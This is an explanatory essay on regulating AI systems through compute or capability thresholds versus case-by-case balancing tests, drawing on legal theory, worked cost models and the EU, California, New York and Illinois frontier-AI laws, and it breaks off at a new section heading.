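# Threshold tests and balancing tests for regulating AI systems by capability or compute

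## What are threshold tests and balancing tests?

People who write rules for artificial intelligence must decide which systems need checks and which, if any, to ban. Lawmakers and AI companies have mostly used two kinds of test. A threshold test depends on whether a system has crossed a fixed line. A balancing test weighs the good a system would do against the harm it might do. Much of the argument about AI regulation is about innovation and risk, and a fixed line appeals partly because it seems to let a government regulate without repeating that argument for every new system.

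Suppose a company has just trained a large language model, and two regulators must decide what to do about it. The first asks only whether the training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The company's engineers look up the figure, which is 1.2 × 10^26, so the answer is yes. The answer would be the same whether the model was about to speed up the search for new antibiotics or had no use.

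The second regulator has to decide whether the model's benefits outweigh its risks. The antibiotics now matter a great deal, and so do the chance that somebody uses the same knowledge of chemistry to make a poison, the number of people it might kill, and how well the company's safeguards work. Two sensible people could look at the same file and disagree.

The first regulator is applying a threshold test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and gives more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. The report acknowledges that most risks rise gradually, while a threshold is abrupt. A model trained with 0.99 × 10^26 operations is about as dangerous as one trained with 1.01 × 10^26, but only the second exceeds a threshold of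 10^26. Any fixed threshold will therefore catch some systems that pose no serious risk (over-inclusion) and miss some that do (under-inclusion).

The second regulator's method is familiar from constitutional law. The encyclopedia entry *Balancing Test* explains that in American free speech cases, a court may weigh the interest in speaking freely against the interest the government's law protects. It may decide, for example, that letting people hand out pamphlets matters more than keeping streets clean. Google's 2018 AI principles used the same method for products that carried a material risk of harm, committing the company to go ahead only if it believed that the "benefits substantially outweigh the risks". The commitment sets no fixed threshold, so whoever applies it has to weigh each product separately.

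A balancing test needs a common unit for benefits and harms, and there may not be one. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online glossary, advises readers to ask whether the two sides of a proposed balancing test can be measured in the same units. If they can't, the test won't work. Our second regulator must weigh new antibiotics against a small chance of a mass poisoning, and might be able to compare them by counting lives saved and lives lost. It is less clear how to weigh cheaper software against a slightly higher chance of a very large disaster.

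### Counting the operations

The first regulator looks at training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform in training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

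For most language models there is a handy approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the chunks of text, often a word or part of a word, on which it trains. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, explain where the six comes from. Running a token through the model costs roughly two operations per parameter. Working backwards from the model's error, to find out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much again, so four. Two and four make six. (Some models use only part of themselves for any given token, and then only the active parameters count.)

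If the imagined model has one trillion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, this shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 that Erben and colleagues report from a detailed count.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an earlier paper with the same main title, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip now some years old, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full theoretical speed. At that speed, about 10,000 of these chips would take a year to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs get only 20% to 60% of the theoretical speed, so the number of chips would be more like 17,000 to 50,000. A company would therefore not cross the threshold by accident, and it can work out in advance whether it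 will.

The threshold is still slightly imprecise. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on the EU's AI Act, lets developers report estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a reported 1.2 × 10^26 could mean anything between 0.84 and 1.56 × 10^26, on either side of our first regulator's threshold. Someone also has to decide which operations count. The Commission includes the computing used to generate private artificial training data, even samples the developer discarded, but excludes the computing used to test the model. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because later fine-tuning usually added only about 1% when they wrote. These disagreements are about how to measure computing, and resolving them doesn't require judging whether the model is worth having.

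### Lines closer to the harm

Compute is useful to a regulator because models trained with more of it tend to be able to do more, and some of what they can do is dangerous. A regulator could instead base the threshold on the dangerous ability itself, rather than on compute.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a capability threshold as a level of ability, fixed beforehand, at which a developer needs extra safety measures. A typical one would be the ability to materially help someone acquire a biological weapon. A risk threshold goes further and limits how likely an outcome of a given severity may be. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat the risk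 of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that such a limit might forbid a system from increasing, by more than a set number of percentage points, the chance that cybercriminals cause a set amount of damage.

A model's risk depends on more than its capability. A model that can explain how to make a toxin poses less risk if few people who want a toxin can access it, or if hospitals and police are prepared for an attack. A risk threshold accounts for these factors and a capability threshold does not, so a risk threshold is better in principle. But using one requires estimating the risk, and Koessler and colleagues regard current estimates for AI as highly unreliable. AI has no long record of accidents to draw on, as aviation does. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help decide where to set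 capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

A developer can also calculate compute before training begins, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Thresholds set closer to the harm rely on measurements that come later and are less certain.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a sensible check on any risk threshold, which is that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on the same model. The training compute threshold of 10^26 operations passes, except perhaps in borderline cases. A threshold such as "materially helps someone acquire a biological weapon" might not. If evaluators disagree about what counts as material help, they have to use judgment to apply the threshold even though its wording is fixed, which makes it more like a balancing test.

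### Three jobs a threshold can do

The consequences of crossing a threshold matter as much as what it measures, because people use the word "threshold" for some very different arrangements.

A threshold can be a filter that selects which systems get a closer look, without deciding whether to restrict them. For instance, the Federal Reserve supervises American banks with at least $250 billion in assets more closely, but banks are allowed to be that large. Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds should mostly work this way, because compute is such a crude guide to danger. If our first regulator uses its threshold as a filter, the imagined company now has to notify the government and test its model, which may well turn out to be fine.

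A threshold can also be a prohibition, where crossing the line decides the outcome. American law caps the lead in the accessible parts of children's products at 100 parts per million, and a toy above the cap can't be sold, whatever its benefits. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes similar schemes for AI, in which no one could develop or deploy a model above an upper compute line, apart from a few exceptions. In milder versions, a developer above the line may go ahead once it has put particular safeguards in place. Catching a harmless model by mistake does far more damage with a prohibition than with a filter, because the model never reaches anyone instead of just going through some unnecessary testing.

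The remaining kind of threshold, unlike the others, applies to the burden that the regulation itself imposes. If a rule places a light burden on a protected activity, a court upholds it without requiring the government to show that it does more good than harm. If the burden is heavy, the government has to justify the rule. Dorf, in *Incidental Burdens on Fundamental Rights*, finds that the US Supreme Court tends to look closely at "substantial" burdens when laws restrict speech, religion or privacy as a side effect. The substantial-obstacle standard, which American courts have applied to abortion and interstate commerce, is another threshold of this kind. Under it, a rule with a legitimate aim stands unless it seriously impedes the protected activity, regardless of how large the rule's benefits are.

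Filters and prohibitions are thresholds on the system, and they protect the public from it, while a threshold on the burden protects an activity from the regulator. The two are easy to confuse because people talk about "crossing the threshold" in both cases, but crossing them has opposite effects. When a model crosses 10^26 FLOP, its developer acquires duties, so lowering a compute threshold brings more models under regulation. When a rule crosses the line for a substantial burden, the government has to justify the rule, so lowering that threshold opens more regulations to challenge.

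The same law can involve both a compute threshold and a burden threshold. Suppose a statute requires every developer above 10^26 FLOP to send the government its safety test results. The compute threshold determines who has to report. Under a burden threshold, whether the statute survives a challenge would depend on how much the requirement burdens developers. A week of paperwork would presumably pass. If the statute also made developers wait 18 months for a licence, the burden would be far heavier, even though the compute threshold hadn't changed.

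### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have long debated a similar distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, but a judge or official decides much of what a standard requires afterwards.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) is the classic economic treatment. Rules usually take more work to create, because someone has to do the research and pick the number. Standards take more work to use, both for people deciding what they may do and for the officials who judge them later. When people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are also more likely to follow it. The usual argument for rules is therefore that they are predictable and easy to apply. The usual argument for standards is that they fit individual cases better, because an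 official who can look at all the circumstances doesn't have to punish the driver doing 60 on an empty road at noon or excuse the one doing 54 in fog.

It isn't obvious whether this favors a rule or case-by-case judgment for AI. The effort of writing a rule is easiest to justify when officials will apply it thousands of times, as they do with speed limits. Erben and colleagues suggest that compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and a regulator could conceivably study that many one by one. But each of those models is very expensive to train, and a developer would want to know whether the model will be legal before spending the money. That seems a strong reason for a rule, at least where the penalty for violating it is a ban.

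The distinction between rules and standards doesn't exactly match the one between thresholds and balancing. The 10^26 compute threshold is a rule. "Substantial obstacle" is also a threshold, since a burden either reaches it or doesn't, but lawyers would call it a standard because nobody has put a number on "substantial" and judges have to decide what it means case by case.

### When the weighing happens

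With a speed limit, the weighing happens once, when the legislature writes the rule. Whoever chose 55 rather than 45 or 65 presumably had some view about how many deaths a faster journey is worth. The police officer with the radar gun doesn't repeat that weighing.

Koessler and colleagues describe risk thresholds in much the same way. Their definition of risk covers only harm. Benefits come in earlier, when someone chooses how much risk is acceptable. That person must also decide how much weight to give the cost of safety measures and how to handle uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues see no conflict between the two methods. Their report's first principle is that AI policy should balance the technology's benefits against its material risks, and a later chapter advises on designing thresholds.

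The claim that a threshold avoids weighing innovation against risk can mean two things. The first is that nobody weighs them when applying the threshold. This is true almost by definition for a line at 10^26 FLOP, and it is useful to both the company and the regulator. The second, much stronger claim is that nobody has to weigh them even when choosing the line. Whether that claim can be defended is the main question here, since somebody had some reason for choosing 10^26 over 10^25.

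A threshold on the burden raises a similar question. A judge deciding whether an 18-month wait for a licence is a "substantial" obstacle is supposed to consider only the wait. That could be hard if the reason for the wait is that the model might help someone start a pandemic.

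## Does a threshold avoid weighing benefits against risks, or do the weighing in advance?

An economist would probably say that whoever sets a threshold weighs benefits against risks once, on everyone's behalf. Suppose a regulator plans to ban every AI system trained with more than a certain amount of compute and must choose the amount. A very low threshold will block many useful systems that would never have hurt anyone, while a very high one will let dangerous systems through. The regulator wants to minimize the sum of the harm from the systems it allows and the benefits people miss because of the ban.

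The regulator could start with a very high line and lower it a little at a time. Each step bans a few more systems, the ones just under the old line. The regulator should keep going as long as those newly banned systems would, on average, do more harm than good. The best line is therefore where the expected harm of a system right at the line equals its expected benefit.

In symbols, let h(x) be the expected harm of a system trained with compute x, b(x) its expected benefit, and f(x) the number of systems of that size. If the line is at t, the total loss is

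L(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(x) f(x) dx + ∫ₜ^∞ b(x) f(x) dx

The left-hand integral is the harm from systems the regulator allows, and the right-hand one is the benefit lost from systems it bans. Raising t slightly allows the systems at t, which changes the loss at a rate of (h(t) − b(t)) × f(t). At the best threshold that rate is zero, so h(t) = b(t).

Suppose a system trained with 10^25 operations has an expected harm of 2 and an expected benefit of 5. At 10^26 operations both are 6, and at 10^27 the harm is 20 and the benefit 8. The best threshold is 10^26, where harm starts to exceed benefit. If new uses then double the benefits at every level of compute, the best threshold rises to somewhere between 10^26 and 10^27. A regulator who sets the threshold this way has to judge how useful AI is.

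A threshold set where harm equals benefit works only if harm overtakes benefit as systems grow. If benefit overtook harm instead, that would be the worst place for the threshold, because a ban above it would stop the systems most worth having. It isn't obvious that harm grows faster, since good and bad uses both depend on what a model can do.

Kaplow's 1992 article is consistent with this view, since it distinguishes rules from standards by when the law's content is decided. A legislature could study the antibiotics and the poisons before it writes a rule, or a judge could study them once a case arrives, and the two might reach the same conclusion.

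Kaplow also separates when a rule's content is decided from how simple the rule is. A compute threshold is over-inclusive and under-inclusive, as people often complain of fixed rules, largely because it is simple. A rule can be as detailed as its writers like. A legislature could set the line at 10^26 operations for most models, put it much lower for models trained on genetic sequences, and exempt weather forecasting. That rule would fit the risks better than a single number, and the legislature would still have decided everything in advance.

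### Reasons an official has to ignore

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a reason to think that an official applying a threshold differs from one applying a balancing test in more than having some of the weighing already done. Raz argued that there are "exclusionary reasons", which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. Moore, in *Requiem for a Concept*, reports that Raz considered this the "central new idea concerning practical reason" in the book *Practical Reason and Norms*. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, quotes a list of things that Raz thought the idea helped to explain, including promises, orders and what Raz called mandatory rules.

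Suppose a ban covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and an official has to apply it to a model that used 1.2 × 10^26. The company says the model will help to find new antibiotics. An official who is balancing would weigh that benefit against the risks. One who thinks rules deserve some respect might also give weight to the rule, but a large enough benefit would still outweigh it. If the ban is a mandatory rule in Raz's sense, the official doesn't weigh the benefit at all, whether the antibiotics would save a hundred lives or a million.

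Raz similarly wrote that an authority's decision is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends", in a passage quoted in Himma's *Just 'cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*. An official who considered those reasons again would be redoing the authority's job.

But the decision does *depend* on those reasons. Raz's account allows for the legislature having weighed antibiotics against poisons before it chose the number. It is therefore a good reply to the claim that applying a threshold is balancing in disguise, but it doesn't address the claim that choosing one is. Some philosophers also accept that exclusionary reasons exist but deny that it is sensible to ignore a good reason completely. Their objection is stronger when a million lives are at stake.

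Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, reaches a similar position by considering a rule's purpose. A restaurant has a sign reading "No dogs allowed", presumably to prevent noise and mess, and a customer arrives with a well-behaved guide dog. A manager who lets the dog in serves the rule's purpose but disregards the rule. For Schauer, a rule exists only to the extent that people follow its terms even when doing so fails to serve its purpose. If the manager judged each dog by its behavior, the sign would be a rule of thumb. DeCew, reviewing Schauer's book on the subject, notes that a rule is not defective merely because it covers too much or too little. Such mismatches come with having any rule, though they do raise the question of whether to revise it.

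A very large weather model might exceed the threshold even though everybody agrees that it is harmless. A ban that works as a rule would still prohibit anyone from running it.

Schauer defends having officials follow a rule even when they can see that its result is wrong, partly because officials make mistakes too. An official with the power to excuse harmless models will sometimes excuse a dangerous one, perhaps because the company's lawyers were persuasive. Schauer asks whether it would be immoral to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand to one that makes ten, even though some of the six are obvious to the person making them. The comparison won't always favor the rule, and Schauer has some sympathy for the view that people overestimate how often officials get things wrong.

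Schauer's other reason is that a rule divides power between whoever makes it and whoever applies it. The US Constitution requires senators to be at least 30. Congress might have excellent evidence that 35 is a better guide to maturity, but it still couldn't apply 35 instead, because rewriting the Constitution isn't its job. Where one body both makes and applies the rules, Schauer thinks they have little or no role. That seems to be a problem for AI companies' own safety policies. If a company can rewrite its capability threshold in the week a model crosses it, the threshold is closer to a rule of thumb. This problem doesn't arise when a legislature sets the threshold and an agency applies it.

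Schauer also describes an arrangement between strict rules and open balancing, and thinks that much of American law works this way. Officials follow the rule unless they have a very strong reason not to. A skeptic might object that they can't know whether such a reason exists without weighing everything, so the rule saves no effort. Schauer's tentative answer is that they take a quick look. They don't search for exceptions but do consider obvious ones, so they still weigh benefits against risks, but only occasionally. For example, an official might allow a banned model during an epidemic that the model could end, without studying the benefits of every other model over the threshold.

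Without case-by-case weighing, then, the company loses an argument it could otherwise have made, and the official loses the power to accept it. But Schauer's point about mistakes is itself a comparison of losses. Somebody has to make that comparison, and its result depends on the size of the losses, before deciding whether officials should have that power.

### A hundred systems

Imagine 100 AI systems, 20 of them above a compute line. Two of the 20 are dangerous, as is 1 of the 80 below the line. A dangerous system does 100 units of harm if nobody restricts it. Restricting a system removes any harm it would have done, and also forgoes 4 units of benefit. (The units are arbitrary.)

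The regulator could also review each system individually and restrict the ones that seem dangerous. Each review costs 1 unit. The reviewers miss 30% of dangerous systems and wrongly restrict 10% of safe ones.

With no rule, the three dangerous systems do 300 units of harm. If the regulator restricts everything above the threshold, people lose 20 × 4 = 80 units of benefit and the dangerous system below the threshold still does 100 units of harm, for a total loss of 180 units.

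Reviewing all 100 systems costs 100 units. On average, the reviewers miss 0.9 dangerous systems, which cause 90 units of harm. They restrict the other 2.1 dangerous systems and 9.7 safe ones, which forgoes 47.2 units of benefit. The review cost, harm and lost benefit total 237.2 units.

The regulator could instead use the line as a filter and review only the 20 systems above it. The reviews cost 20 units, and the reviewers miss 0.6 dangerous systems, which cause 60 units of harm. They restrict 1.4 dangerous systems and 1.8 safe ones, which forgoes 12.8 units of benefit. Adding the 100 units of harm from systems below the line brings the total to 192.8.

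The last column below repeats the arithmetic for restrictions that forgo 8 units of benefit each.

| Policy | Dangerous systems still in use, on average | Total loss if a restriction forgoes 4 | Total loss if a restriction forgoes 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3 | 300 | 300 |
| Restrict everything above the line | 1 | 180 | 260 |
| Review every system | 0.9 | 237.2 | 284.4 |
| Review only systems above the line | 1.6 | 192.8 | 205.6 |

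If each restriction forgoes a benefit of b units, the blunt policy of restricting everything above the line loses 100 + 20b and the filter loses 180 + 3.2b. The losses are equal when b is about 4.8. At 4 units, the blunt policy is best, even though 18 of the 20 systems it stops are safe. At 8 units, the filter is much better.

An official can enforce the blunt policy without knowing whether b is 4 or 8, but the legislature choosing between the policies must at least guess whether b is above or below 4.8.

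This example also roughly illustrates the rule about the marginal system. The average expected harm per system is 200 ÷ 20 = 10 above the line and 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25 below it. Restricting every system above the line is therefore better than doing nothing as long as each restriction forgoes less than 10 in benefits, while restricting systems below the line makes sense only if each restriction forgoes less than 1.25.

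### What the result depends on

If reviews were free and always correct, reviewers would restrict only the three dangerous systems, for a total loss of 12. The case for a threshold in this example therefore rests entirely on the cost of reviews and reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers missed 20% of dangerous systems rather than 30%, the filter's loss would be 173.6, lower than the blunt policy's even at 4 units. If a review cost 0.4, the loss from reviewing everything would be only 177.2, the lowest of any policy in the table.

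A filter followed by a review resembles a procedure that American courts use in several areas of law. The plaintiff must first show some harm. If the plaintiff does, the defendant must show a benefit, and the court weighs the two only after both have been shown. Kaplow (2019), in *On the Design of Legal Rules*, argues that courts make worse decisions this way than by open balancing. They sometimes let off defendants whose conduct does more harm than good, and sometimes penalize those whose conduct does more good than harm. A threshold makes the first kind of error when a dangerous system falls below it, because nobody reviews that system.

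The article also criticizes how these procedures collect evidence. That objection is weaker against a compute filter, because looking up a model's training compute takes little effort, while proving harm in court can take years. In the example, reviewing the 80 systems below the line would cost 80 units and prevent 70 units of harm on average, so the filter does better than reviewing everything, despite the dangerous system it misses.

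The example also gives every restricted system the same value, and raising the value of just one can reverse the ranking. Suppose the antibiotics model is one of the 18 safe systems above the line and is worth 100 units rather than 4. The loss from restricting everything above the line rises from 180 to 276. Under the filter, the loss rises only from 192.8 to 202.4, because reviewers have a 10% chance of wrongly restricting that model. If a few models produce most of the benefit of AI, blunt lines look much worse than an average would suggest.

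A larger harm can have the opposite effect. If a dangerous system does 1,000 units of harm rather than 100, each of the four policies loses more than 1,000. Restricting all 100 systems loses only 400, so the regulator should do that instead of drawing a line. Estimates of AI risk can easily differ by more than a factor of ten, and an argument about where to put a line may really be a disagreement about the size of the risk.

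Finally, the developers in the example don't react to the threshold, but real developers would. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, models a government that regulates only firms whose output exceeds a certain level. The government can observe a firm's output but not its efficiency. The most efficient firms stay large and accept regulation, while the least efficient would be small anyway. Some firms in between produce exactly as much as they can without being regulated, so they cluster at the threshold.

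Raising the line slightly lets the clustered firms produce more, and it tempts some regulated firms to shrink until they are exempt. If the best line is one with firms in all these groups, the two effects must cancel out:

(h_R × q_R − h_N × q_E) × m + G = 0

q_E is the threshold, and q_R is the output of a regulated firm that is about to shrink. Each unit of output does harm h_R with regulation and a larger harm h_N without it. m is the rate at which firms shrink as the threshold rises. G is the sum, over all the clustered firms, of the value of one more unit of output minus its production cost and the harm it does.

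The term in brackets is the change in harm when a firm shrinks to escape regulation, and it can be positive or negative. Suppose a firm makes 100 units with a harm of 1 each. If it cuts output to 60 units and the harm per unit rises to 1.5, total harm falls from 100 to 90, but if the harm per unit rises to 2, total harm increases to 120.

The cost of complying with regulation doesn't appear directly in the condition, because a firm on the verge of shrinking would save as much in compliance costs as it would give up in profit. Compliance costs do influence which firm is on the verge, but Kaplow shows that higher costs need not justify a higher threshold. So even if AI rules are expensive to follow, the threshold shouldn't necessarily be high.

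Kaplow's model doesn't carry over neatly to AI. It treats harm as proportional to output, as a factory's pollution might be, but there is no reason to expect an AI system trained with half the compute to be half as dangerous. Whether evasion ruins a compute threshold therefore depends on how dangerous a system developers can build below it. In the example, suppose developers shrink half the systems above the threshold to get below it, including one of the dangerous ones. If that system stays as dangerous as before, restricting everything above the threshold loses 240 rather than 180, and reviewing every system becomes the best policy, with a loss of 237.2. If shrinking makes the system safe, the same restriction loses only 140, ignoring any benefit lost by making the systems smaller.

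### Lines that come from a tolerable level of harm

All of this assumes the regulator wants to minimize total loss. A regulator might instead decide how much harm is tolerable and set the threshold to keep harm below that level. Some people would say that such a threshold involves no trade-off, so the argument that every threshold reflects earlier weighing of benefits against risks must be wrong.

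Suppose the legislature says that, on average, no more than one dangerous system in the hundred may remain in use. Restricting everything above the line satisfies this limit, and so does reviewing every system. The filter leaves 1.6 dangerous systems in use, so the regulator can't choose it, even though it had the smallest total loss at 8 units per restriction. Benefits still help to decide between the two policies that satisfy the limit, and reviewing every system has the smaller total loss once a restriction forgoes more than about 11 units. But benefits don't affect whether a policy satisfies the limit, so this kind of limit works differently from one that minimizes loss.

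Tolerating one dangerous system rather than zero suggests that someone accepted some risk in exchange for the systems' benefits. To be sure of zero, the regulator would have to restrict all 100 systems, which the legislature presumably didn't want. American aviation regulators accept a tiny chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour for a similar reason, since the only way to eliminate that chance is to ground the planes. In their work on risk thresholds, Koessler and colleagues likewise consider benefits when deciding how much risk to accept.

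A legislature could set a threshold without weighing benefits against risks. It could believe that people have a right not to bear more than a certain risk from other people's projects, however profitable the projects are. Or it could allow only risks that add almost nothing to the dangers people already live with. Schauer allows for limits like these, since adopting a rule is always a means to some end, but the end needn't come from comparing consequences. Such a legislature could pick 10^26 because it expects larger models to exceed the tolerable risk, which would require an estimate of harm but not of benefit.

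An observer can calculate the value that a threshold implies for safety, but that isn't evidence that anybody weighed benefits against risks. If restricting each of the 20 systems above a threshold forgoes 50 units of benefit, the legislature gives up 1,000 units to stop the two that are dangerous. An economist might argue that it must therefore value stopping each dangerous system at 500 units or more, but the same calculation would work for a threshold chosen at random.

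A better test is to ask what the legislature would do if the benefits grew. If each restriction forgoes 50 units of benefit, the smallest total loss that satisfies the limit is 780, from reviewing every system, while having no rule loses 300. If the legislature would keep the limit anyway because it thinks the public has a right to that much safety, it has set a threshold without weighing innovation against risk. (Whether such a limit should hold no matter how much benefit is lost is a further question.) If it would relax the limit, it has weighed them, even if the limit in the law is defined only in terms of harm.

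## What do compute thresholds in AI law do, and which systems do they wrongly catch or miss?

California's legislature openly weighed benefits against risks before setting a compute threshold. In the findings that open Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, it wrote that AI policy "should balance the technology's benefits and the potential for material risks". The rest of the law, reproduced in the AI rules database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and lists duties for developers above it, none of which depend on how useful a model is.

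The EU, New York and Illinois have also enacted compute thresholds. All four thresholds are filters that determine which developers have to give the government information, publish documents or test their models for dangers. Developers that cross one don't need government approval before releasing a model.

### Four laws

The EU's threshold is the lowest, at 10^25 training operations. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities", and it classifies models with such capabilities as posing systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). According to Heim and Koessler, their developers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the models from hackers.

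A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. Developers often know beforehand because they allocate computing power well before training ends, according to a passage from the Act's preamble on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* page.

The EU threshold is a rebuttable presumption. A developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. Under the Commission's guidelines, that argument should concern what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The company with the antibiotics model from earlier couldn't rebut the presumption by citing the antibiotics,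 since the only issue is whether the model is dangerous. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the models above. The developer of a designated model can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but needs new reasons.

The three American states use a threshold of 10^26 and add a test of the developer's size. In California, anyone who trains a general-purpose model above the threshold is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk (roughly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident).

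A frontier developer counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and send the state a summary of any risks from models it uses internally.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version in March 2026. The new version closely tracks California's law, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, allows 72 hours for reporting incidents and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's cost of administering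 the law.

Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law goes further than the other two states' by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), but it delays the audits and the safety framework until 2028 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, as does New York's (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so California's is the only one of the three already in force.

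| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Main duties above the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | Applies since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million, for the heavier duties | Publish a report on each model; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | In force |
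| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same | As in California; large developers also file a disclosure statement | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois Act | 10^26 | Same | As in New York; large developers also pay for a yearly audit | Starts January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |

Suppose the company with the antibiotics model, which used 1.2 × 10^26 operations, had revenue of $400 million last year. It has all the duties of a systemic-risk developer in the EU, but only the lighter set of duties in California. If its revenue rises to $600 million this year, California will require it to have a safety framework next year, even if the model hasn't changed.

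### Judgment above the threshold

The duties that apply above the threshold are less precise than the threshold. A large developer in California must review the "adequacy" of its safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model, and must update its framework "as appropriate". It must report on internal use every three months or on "another reasonable schedule". The law excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". In Illinois, auditors will have to judge whether a company has "substantially complied".

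Applying most of these words requires judgment but not a balancing test. An auditor can decide whether a company followed its own framework, and an official can decide whether three months is a reasonable interval between reports, without asking whether the model is worth having.

"Adequacy" is harder to apply without weighing benefits against risks. No safeguard removes all risk, so a developer that calls its safeguards adequate must have some idea of how much remaining risk is acceptable, and it may accept more for a model it expects to be very useful or profitable. The state laws mostly leave this judgment, and any weighing of a particular model's benefits against its risks, to the developer. It chooses its own capability thresholds, describes what it will do when a model reaches them, and must then do it.

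New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is the closest the enacted state laws come to a prohibition. The statement covers things like the company's owners and addresses, so a company could satisfy the rule however dangerous its model was.

Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, has the same threshold of 10^26 but would go further by forbidding a large developer to use or deploy a model that poses "unreasonable catastrophic risk". American courts often decide whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing it with the burden of avoiding it. The compute threshold would still determine which models were considered, and something like a balancing test would determine whether the developer could use or deploy them.

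### How well compute tracks danger

A threshold is a useful filter only if dangerous systems are more common above it than below it. In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued that compute meets this condition, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article by Pistillo and co-authors, also favored compute as a first screen.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, was much more pessimistic, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, so the thresholds governments had adopted would probably fail to reduce risk. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) objected similarly, citing techniques that let developers train good models with much less compute. By 2025 the two sides partly agreed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* described compute as most useful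 as an initial measure, and listed better data, model designs and other optimizations as ways to increase capability without more compute.

The research group Epoch AI has some evidence of how closely training compute is related to scores on standard tests. Many developers don't disclose their compute, so the group sometimes estimates it from a model's scores. When it checked this method on models whose compute it already knew, leaving each one out in turn and predicting its compute from the others, the predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

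That is good enough to tell a model trained with 10^24 operations from one trained with 10^26, but not to sort models near a threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. Its scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. The worst miss was DeepSeek-V2, which performed like a model trained with 4.6 times as much compute. (Epoch AI made the comparison easier by including only models that were fairly efficient for their time. Across several years of progress, the relationship would be looser.)

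Efficiency gains create a larger problem because they reduce the compute needed for any given ability. Suppose some dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. It would take 3.3 × 10^25 operations in a year and 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. Developers could then produce it while staying below all four thresholds.

A real example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several difficult tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek reported that the model underlying R1 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Epoch AI believes o1 was above the threshold, though it couldn't estimate by how much. If o1 deserved a closer look, R1 probably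 did too.

### Small models that learn from large ones

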